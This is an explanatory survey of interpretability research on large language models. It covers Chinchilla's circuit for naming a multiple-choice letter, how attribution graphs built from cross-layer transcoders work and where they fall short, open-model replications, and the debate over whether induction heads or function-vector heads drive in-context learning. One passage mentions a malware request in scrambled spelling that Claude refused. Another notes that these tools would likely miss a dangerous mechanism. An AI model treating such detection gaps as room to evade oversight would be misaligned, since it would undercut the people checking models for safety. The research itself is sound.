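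Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, using DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and a task that smaller versions of the model could not do.

### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

The task comes from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and stops just before the answer's letter. The model has to work out which answer is right and output its letter. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of Chinchilla, scored by the letter or by the text of the answer. Guessing would score 25%.

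| Parameters | By letter | By text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better than chance on the text but not on the letter. Lieberum and colleagues infer that it has some of the knowledge but can't match an answer to its letter. A gap of 6 percentage points is weak evidence for that, so they also wrote questions that require no knowledge, such as "Which of the following options corresponds to 'concent'?", with "concent" among the options. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on these. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters, which means they had learned the format but not how to choose the correct letter.

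The circuit analysis covers only Chinchilla's ability to match an answer to its letter. It also uses only six MMLU topics, on which the model does particularly well.

### The 45 components

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers. Patching each one individually would have been slow, so the researchers began with a faster measure. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each component adds directly to the logit of each letter. They then subtracted the component's average over the four letters. For example, if a head adds 0.9 to the logit of B and 0.1 to each of the others (invented numbers), the average is 0.3 and its net effect on B is 0.6. A head that adds 0.5 to all four letters has a net effect of zero because it doesn't favor any of them.

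Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers, less than 1% of the model's components) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. The 80% is not a faithfulness score, because it excludes components that lower the correct letter's score and any effects that pass through later components. Comparing the 45 components with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small would also be unfair, because the 45 include only components near the end of the computation.

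Lieberum and colleagues ran a better test using patching. They ran the model on one prompt, copied the outputs of all 45 components into a run on another, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's correct letter. It mostly did, and the patch recovered most of the model's accuracy on these topics.

Patching one component at a time gave less clear results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this. They suspect that later layers reduce scores that are too strong, or that other components compensate.

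They sorted the 32 heads into four groups by where each head attends from the last position of the prompt:

| Group | Where it attends |
|---|---|
| Correct-letter | The label of the right answer |
| Uniform | All four labels about equally |
| Single-letter | Mostly one fixed label, whichever answer is right |
| Amplification | The last few tokens, probably to strengthen information already there |

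The groups have no sharp boundaries between them. Most of the 13 MLP layers were also specialised. Each raised the score of one or two letters when those letters were the correct answer, and did little, or even some harm, when the answer was another letter. Much of what looks like a single general ability therefore comes from components that could not do the task alone.

The correct-letter heads come closest to a general solution. They attend to the letters and not to the answers. In an option such as "(B) 1945", the letter comes before the answer, so the model's vector at "B" contains nothing about 1945. The model has therefore probably identified the right answer before these heads act. Because the heads don't attend to the answers, Lieberum and colleagues ruled out a mechanism in which the model copies the letter forward to "1945", finds the right answer there and reads off the letter,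 as an induction head would.

Much of the information that Chinchilla's correct-letter heads use comes from head 18 of layer 24, which attends from the last position to the text of the right answer. This information changes the queries of the correct-letter heads, which then attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues call this kind of head a content gatherer, the same name that Merullo and colleagues use for heads that direct the mover heads in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads similarly change the queries of name-mover heads, which do the copying. The last two steps in Chinchilla therefore resemble the small-model circuits, although a guess based on induction heads would have pointed to the wrong tokens. Lieberum and colleagues diagrammed the earlier steps but did not confirm every connection.

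### What the correct-letter heads respond to

So far, this shows which heads matter. Lieberum and colleagues next asked what the heads match when they pick out a letter. In Chinchilla, each query and each key is a list of 128 numbers. They split each list into its average over many prompts and the part specific to the prompt:

q · k = (q̄ + Δq) · (k̄ + Δk) = q̄·k̄ + Δq·k̄ + q̄·Δk + Δq·Δk

Only the last term, Δq·Δk, contained significant information about which letter was right. The researchers looked for the few directions along which Δq and Δk varied most. Three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variation, and the heads worked as well with these three as with all 128 dimensions. In the head with the largest direct effect, head 62 of layer 40, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each right answer pointed towards the matching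 corner, though less cleanly.

If the key for each letter is nearly the same in every prompt, the keys form roughly four points, which span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The compression is therefore less surprising than it sounds, and it doesn't show what the directions mean. They could represent "second item in a list" or "the item labelled B", which always coincide on ordinary questions.

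Lieberum and colleagues separated them by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Other separators between the answers, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | The model did the task badly, and the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers |

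The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the letters A to D. If they tracked only place, using random letters should have made no difference, and if they tracked only the letters A to D, the three directions should have recovered nothing. With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, and with numbers they were shorter still. Token position can't explain the matching, because the patched prompts had different lengths.

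The researchers summarised the head's behaviour in a few lines of pseudocode: find the number of the right item, attend to the label with that number, and raise that label's score. They say this is only a first approximation and does not predict how the heads behave on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. They also report, without showing the data, that largely the same components produced the answers to the "concent" questions. So the explanation carries over to new content in the same format but only partly to new labels.

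### Whether size causes the mess

Nanda, a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, posted it online in 2023 and wrote that his "personal guess" was that such mechanisms are messy in models of every size. He had become mildly more optimistic that researchers could work on small models, where experiments are much faster. The Chinchilla analysis had taken many months of manual work.

The paper does not test his guess. The smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task, so there was no small version of the mechanism to compare. The guess does fit what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads carry both the position of a name and the name itself. Two replies under Nanda's post give reasons to expect such mixtures, and neither reason depends on the number of parameters. The first is that if several features all point to the right answer, training doesn't favor using only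 one of them. The second is that if the second option is always labelled B in training, nothing pushes the model to distinguish "second" from "B".

But even if small and large models are equally messy, that only makes small models a good place to develop methods. Small and large models could still have different mechanisms, and Lieberum and colleagues leave open whether different models use similar algorithms for this task.

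Lieberum and colleagues doubt that the task requires a large model. In a footnote, they attribute the ability's late appearance to the rarity of multiple-choice questions in the training data, not to any difficulty for neural networks. If they are right, later models should manage the task at smaller sizes. Shao and colleagues found circuits for simple multiple-choice questions in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models, and the circuit in the larger model fully matched that model's score. This is indirect evidence that smaller models can do the task, since a model that chose at random would have no such score to match. The gap between 7 and 70 billion parameters probably reflects Chinchilla and its training text more than transformers in general. Nobody seems to have checked whether the smaller Llama models choose the letter with the same kinds of heads as Chinchilla.

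### How an attribution graph works

In the Chinchilla study, Lieberum and colleagues measured what each of the 13 MLP layers contributed as a whole and left the layers' internal workings to future work. Attribution graphs address this gap by splitting the output of MLP layers into features.

The idea came from work on small models. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained auxiliary networks called transcoders to imitate single MLP layers in models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it imitates, but only a few are active at a time, which makes the units easier to interpret. The researchers examined 50 random units from a Pythia-410M transcoder and found a clear pattern in 41.

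In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into the method that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They demonstrated it on a small 18-layer model, which completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

1. *Train a stand-in for the MLP layers.* The stand-in is a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer, it reads the residual stream h and computes the activations of its features, a. Features from that layer and all earlier ones then add up to an estimate of the MLP layer's output:

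   a(l) = J(E(l) · h(l))

   ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

E and D are matrices learned in training, and J is a function that sets small values to zero. Training penalises the transcoder for inaccurate estimates and for having many features active at once. The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for the transcoder.

2. *Correct it for one prompt.* On a given prompt, the researchers add an error term to each estimate, equal to the real output minus ŷ. They also fix every attention head's pattern at what it was in the original run. The corrected replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on this prompt.

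3. *Calculate the connections.* With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "D" (invented numbers), it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The contributions from all earlier features, tokens and error terms add up to the whole input.

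4. *Prune the graph.* Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers keep the features and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten features at a cost of 20% of the behaviour explained.

5. *Group and label the features.* Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Since all three help to produce the D, the researchers put them in one group. They do this by hand.

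6. *Test the result in the original model.* The researchers suppress a group of features and check whether the changes match the graph. Suppressing the group for either "Digital" or "Analytics", for example, weakened the features for saying "DA".

The last step is necessary because the error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2 even if the transcoder is poor, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism.

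### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and say it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their rough estimate of how often they felt they had learned something, not a measured success rate. They present only the successes, including the account of addition and the planned rhymes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

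Some figures are available for how well the transcoders imitate each model. These come from the largest transcoder Ameisen and colleagues trained for each.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The error for Claude was nearly twice as high as for the 18-layer model, even with three times as many features. This suggests that the method needs far more features to do equally well on a more capable model, though two models are not enough to show a trend. Without the error terms, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. That test was hard because it left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

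Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over more layers. A single arrow between neighbouring steps in a graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain of arrows.

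Fixing the attention patterns causes the most serious gaps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified B as correct. They found three features by hand that respond to correct answers in multiple-choice questions, and showed that these mattered, but could only conjecture how attention used them. Lieberum and colleagues had traced this step in Chinchilla two years earlier, using patching and attention patterns.

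The graphs also fail to explain why induction heads, the best-known motif from small models, attend where they do. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods do better on such prompts. Nearly every class of head in the IOI circuit is defined by where it attends, so a researcher who relied on these graphs to check whether small-model circuits recur in Claude would miss much of what defines those circuits.

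In other cases, the graph is mostly error terms. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware, using scrambled spelling in the request, and Claude refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### Whether the graphs hold for other prompts

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so extending its explanation to other prompts takes further work. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them. Features also covered fewer contexts as the transcoder grew. The graphs for two prompts can therefore differ even if the model does the same thing on both, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound.

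The researchers can also calculate connections that don't depend on the prompt by multiplying one feature's output weights by another's input weights. Most of the results were hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. The method worked for addition, where the researchers could restrict the calculation to features active on two-digit sums and test all 10,000 prompts. Their account of that one task applies well beyond the example 36 + 59.

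Addition has also been compared between models using a single method, which the separate studies of arithmetic did not do. Ameisen and colleagues report the same structure in the 18-layer model and in the more capable Claude 3.5 Haiku, with clearer patterns in Claude. Claude's features were also more general. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. Some of the difference could come from the transcoders, since Claude's had more features and a higher error.

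To be useful for safety, a method needs to find a dangerous mechanism if there is one. Lindsey and colleagues think their method might catch some problems by luck but would very likely miss the relevant computation. They say that finding nothing should reduce suspicion of a model only modestly.

### Replications on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the work on Claude, but the method spread quickly to models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library in May, two months after the original papers. In August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a joint account of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) reported that Qwen3 4B was among the first models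 to get a public interface.

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* studied the Greater-Than task, whose circuit earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2 small. The replication supported the claim that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure without much guidance, but hinted that they may break a mechanism into different parts than the older methods do. This makes it harder to compare small models with large ones, because researchers have mostly described small models in terms of attention heads and Claude in terms of features.

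The replications also show that a graph's general structure can recur in another developer's model. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found very similar graphs for a two-step question about state capitals in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the mid-size Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. People interpreted both graphs by hand, so they may have seen the steps they expected. *ADAG* replaces this manual interpretation with automatic grouping and labelling.

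*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a similar aim. A language model writes four or five variants of a prompt, keeping the sentence structure but changing the places or people. The researchers can then see how features respond when only the content changes, which partly tests whether a label fits more than one prompt. They used Gemma-2-2B, and their graphs again leave attention fixed.

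Automation matters because, by Anthropic's estimate, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) handles longer prompts by building the graph from whole turns of a conversation. In one test, the researchers wrote instructions in 12 paragraphs and then asked eight questions, each meant to depend on a particular paragraph. The influence of the intended paragraph rose every time. The test shows that the graph can locate the relevant instruction, but it gives little information about the steps between the instruction and the answer.

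In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, added a version of circuit tracing that also traces why attention heads attend where they do. If it works well, researchers could look for induction heads and correct-letter heads in the same graph as the features they act on.

### The largest models so far

The public tools mostly cover smaller models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which describes the open library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning is the same size. Feature dictionaries exist for some larger models, such as the one Neuronpedia lists for Olmo 3 32B. Researchers can examine the features in a dictionary, but it doesn't show how those features combine into a circuit.

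The studies of large models, and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, therefore differ a good deal in what they established.

| Model | Parameters | Behaviour | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Choosing the letter of an answer | The last steps, down to what one type of head matches |
| Llama-3 70B | 70 billion | Completing ABA and ABB patterns | Three types of head, one for each stage |
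| Llama-3 70B | 70 billion | Tracking characters' beliefs | The sequence of lookbacks, but few individual heads |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 405 billion | Tracking characters' beliefs | The main patching experiments, repeated |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Addition, rhyme and other cases | Groups of features on chosen prompts |

The OPT-66B study, on learning from examples in the prompt, also examined a large model. The largest model of known size among those studied is Llama-3.1 405B, which Prakash and colleagues used to check steps they had already worked out in a smaller model.

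Apart from the work on Claude, these analyses relied on experiments designed for a particular task. Patching two stories about Carla's cup can confirm a lookback, but a researcher has to suspect something like a lookback before writing the stories. Attribution graphs are meant to reveal steps that nobody thought to look for, and Lindsey and colleagues expect this to matter more as models become more capable and their mechanisms harder to guess. Among models of known size, most published graphs come from those with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so in larger models researchers have had more opportunity to find mechanisms they expected than ones they didn't.

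## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in large models

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The best-known explanation of it comes from small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) concluded that a different kind of head matters more, and increasingly so as models grow. Both studies found induction heads in models of many sizes, so the dispute is about whether these heads still account for most in-context learning in larger models.

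### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later comes to A again. An induction head makes the model more likely to continue with B. In a story about the Dursleys, A could be "Mrs" and B could be "Dursley" (a single token, for simplicity). The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer:

1. At the first "Dursley", the previous-token head attends one step back and records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mrs".
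2. At the next "Mrs", the induction head computes a query from the current token. It compares this query with the keys at earlier positions, which it computes from what the previous-token head recorded there. The key at "Dursley" therefore encodes "Mrs" and matches the query.
3. The induction head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit.

In simplified form, the attention from position i to position j grows with

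q(token i) · k(token j − 1)

Without the previous-token head, each key would describe only the token at its own position. The query for "Mrs" could then match the earlier "Mrs" but not the token after it. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads because it has no earlier layer to move information about each token to the next position.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second arrangement, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The models they trained could not work this way because those models did not add positional information to the residual stream. So even induction heads, the most familiar motif, can be wired differently in different models.

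Wiring is hard to check in a large model, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model a sequence of n random tokens twice over and score each head by

S = (1/n) × Σ A(second copy of token i, first copy of token i + 1)

where A is the share of attention that the head gives from one position to another. A score of 1 means that the head always attends to the token that came next last time. Random tokens ensure that the model can't predict the sequence from its knowledge of ordinary text.

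The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, but several later studies use the prefix-matching score alone. A head that attends to the right token but doesn't raise its logit would still score highly.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. Yin and Steinhardt call this measure the token-loss difference:

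token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

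| Evidence | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form as the token-loss difference jumps | More than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters | Correlation |
| A change in design that makes induction heads easier to form also brings on the jump | One and two layers | Causal |
| Removing induction heads reduces the token-loss difference | Up to six layers | Causal |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | 13 billion parameters | Examples |

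The change in design let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so induction needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

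The ablations are the most direct evidence. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. Removing these heads also reduced the difference in small models with MLP layers, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence of how much the heads contributed, because MLP layers and attention heads may produce some of the effect together. They did not run ablations on their main series of models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

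For its larger models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relied largely on timing: induction heads formed at about the same point in training as in-context learning improved sharply. But the researchers had saved only about 15 snapshots of each model, too few to show that the two changes happened at exactly the same point. Even if they did, models might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time, and those other mechanisms could explain the improvement.

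Olsson and colleagues also described heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test but do something more abstract on ordinary text. When the model repeats an English sentence in German, one of these heads attends to the English word whose translation should come next. Another works on lists such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. At the colon, it puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories. Based on such cases, they proposed that large models use a "fuzzy" form of induction, which matches a token to earlier ones with a similar meaning or role.

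The final argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that the measurements look much the same in small and large models, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same too. But the paper rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as only medium and correlational. It also warns that larger models have more heads and might develop mechanisms that small models lack the capacity for.

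### Two measures of in-context learning

By "in-context learning", most people mean few-shot learning rather than the token-loss difference. In few-shot learning, the prompt gives a few solved examples and the model has to solve the next one. For example, the model should complete "hot → cold, big → small, wet →" with "dry". Researchers measure the share of such prompts that the model gets right.

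Olsson and colleagues knew of both measures and chose the token-loss difference over few-shot accuracy because it did not depend on their choice of tasks. Their own data give reason to doubt that the two measure the same ability. After the jump, the loss difference was about 0.4 in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, whereas few-shot accuracy generally improves with size. The large model predicted every token better, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens, so a comparison between positions 50 and 500 leaves that lead out.

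The token-loss difference reflects the effect of induction heads well because long texts repeat themselves, and induction heads help predict repeated text. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the jump made the later tokens of "Dursley" easier to predict when the name recurred. It also made "Potter" harder to predict after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

On the antonym prompt, literal induction gives the wrong answer. The last token is an arrow, and the tokens that followed earlier arrows were "cold" and "small", so an induction head would raise the scores of those two words. The correct answer, "dry", appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to "wet".

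### Vectors that encode a task

In 2023, two groups independently found that models store such a rule as a vector. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave a model several examples of a task followed by an arbitrary query, and saved the intermediate-layer vector at the arrow after that query. They then gave the model a new query with no examples and replaced the vector at its arrow with the saved one.

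"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" (Hendel et al., 2023) took a vector of activations from a model that had read a few examples of a task, then inserted it into the same model as it answered a new query without examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their few-shot accuracy. With neither the examples nor the vector, they were right only 10% to 20% of the time. The vector also overrode examples of another task. When the prompt showed how to name the last item of a list and the inserted vector came from prompts about the first item, the model named the first item 78% of the time.

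Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the vector to particular attention heads. Their method is a form of activation patching:

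1. They run the model on many prompts that show a task, such as antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, giving prompts such as "hot → small, big → cold, wet →", so that the examples no longer show the rule.
3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

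score = p(right answer, head replaced) − p(right answer, head unchanged)

If the probability of "dry" rises from 0.05 to 0.12 (invented numbers), the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. A head's final score is its average over prompts and tasks. The heads with the highest scores are called function-vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs on a task is that task's function vector. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 100 in Llama-2 70B, about 2% of the heads in each model.

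The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, with and without the function vector.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they show how much of its successful few-shot performance the vector can reproduce. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to continue a sentence of the form "The word 'x' means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55%. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it starts a computation in the layers that follow rather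 than containing the answer itself.

This is causal evidence from a 70-billion-parameter model, which the 2022 case for induction heads lacked. It shows that the output of these heads is enough to make the model perform a task, but not that the model depends on them when proper examples are available.

In GPT-J, the function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would also attend to those answers from the last arrow, because they followed the earlier arrows. But not all function-vector heads behave like induction heads on other texts with repeated tokens.

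### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the four GPT-2 models and Llama-2 7B. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score, and counted the top 2% on each score as heads of that type.

In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. These percentages represent very few heads. The top 2% is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024 heads, but only one in the smallest Pythia, so the zero overlap there means little. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers.

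The scores were nevertheless correlated. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high for function vectors. A researcher who ablates the top induction heads will therefore also remove any head that does both jobs, and may blame the loss of induction for an error caused by losing the function vector.

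Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. They had scored the function-vector heads on a separate set of 26 tasks.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
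|---|---|
| Induction heads, no exclusion | Larger drop than with random heads, smaller than with function-vector heads |
| Induction heads, top function-vector heads kept | Above 1 billion parameters, about as little as with random heads |
| Function-vector heads, top induction heads kept | Substantial drop |

The gap between the last two rows widened as the models got larger. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so someone who studied only that model would have been wrong about their relative importance in the larger ones.

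Measured by the token-loss difference, removing induction heads instead did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 study therefore comes from the choice of measure. The earlier ablations can correctly show how small models use repetition in a long text without explaining how larger models learn a task from examples.

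The way Yin and Steinhardt selected the heads favours function-vector heads. They chose these heads for raising the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts and then tested few-shot accuracy, though on other tasks, whereas they chose the induction heads using random tokens. It is therefore unsurprising that the function-vector heads mattered more. But the difference in selection does not explain why removing the purer induction heads did hardly any more harm than removing random heads, which is the more damaging result for the original account.

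Exclusion also doesn't show how much each job contributes in heads that do both. Those heads stay in place when the researchers remove the other induction heads, so any induction they perform continues. The ablation therefore measures only what the removed heads add, which could be little even if induction is useful. A function-vector head just outside the top 2% for induction is also treated as doing no induction, though it may still do some.

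The evidence for a trend with size is weaker than the evidence within each model. Seven of the 12 models come from one family, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. Function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size, and they were low in Llama-2 7B. Adding the function vector restored most of the accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. The claim that function-vector heads become more important in larger models therefore depends on the ablations. Extending it to 70 billion parameters would require the same kind of extrapolation that weakened the original case.

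### Heads that change jobs during training

The correlation between the two scores may come from how the heads develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

Many strong function-vector heads began as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads, but fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Xu compared three models and found a similar turnover among early induction heads.

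Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads appeared. The timing is rough because there were only eight snapshots, but it suggests that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning at first and function-vector heads take over later.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the idea that a model first learns induction, the simpler mechanism, and that some of its induction heads then develop into function-vector heads, which are more effective. This does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

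Yin and Steinhardt also consider the possibility that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score might then fall because the head has taken on more functions, even though it still performs induction. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them hurt accuracy a good deal. The researchers suggest testing whether induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

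### Evidence for induction heads at 8, 20 and 66 billion parameters

The main opposing evidence comes from ablations in larger models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3 8B and InternLM2-20B. For comparison, they separately removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

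The pattern-recognition tasks used arbitrary labels. In the repetition task, the model had to learn that sequences such as "X H X H" are "Foo" and random letters are "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The table gives accuracy with ten examples; guessing would score 50%.

| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction removed | 1% random removed | 3% induction removed | 3% random removed |
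|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3 8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

In Llama-3 8B, removing about ten heads took away most of what the model had learned from the examples of repetition. The effect was weaker in InternLM2-20B, but size may not be the reason, since the models come from different developers.

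Crosbie and Shutova found similar effects on ordinary language tasks. They measured the benefit of examples in the prompt as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When Llama-3 8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 64%, while removing random heads cut it by 12%.

They did not control for the overlap with function-vector heads. Their comparison with random heads from the same layers rules out that any head at that depth would matter as much, but not that some of the removed heads carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same pattern in their own ablations before they excluded function-vector heads. The two studies therefore agree on the effect of removing the heads with the highest induction scores but disagree on its cause.

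In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3 8B, accuracy generally fell by somewhat less than when they removed the heads. In InternLM2-20B, it usually fell further. On the repetition task, blocking this attention in 3% of the heads reduced accuracy to 61.2%, while removing those heads reduced it to 72.5%.

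This is good evidence that the heads depend on an induction-like attention pattern. But the blocked tokens included the labels after earlier colons, and function-vector heads also attend mainly to labels. Any function-vector head among the 3% would therefore have lost its main source of information too. The experiment shows where the important heads get their information, but not whether they use it to copy a label or to encode a task.

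The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement. In these experiments, the right answer was always one of a few labels, such as "Foo" or "Bar", that already appeared in the prompt's examples. A head could therefore supply the answer by copying the label of a similar example, as in fuzzy induction. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as antonyms, the answer is usually a word that doesn't appear in the examples. Induction heads could matter a good deal for classification but little for tasks that require a new answer. Ablation with exclusion on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would test this.

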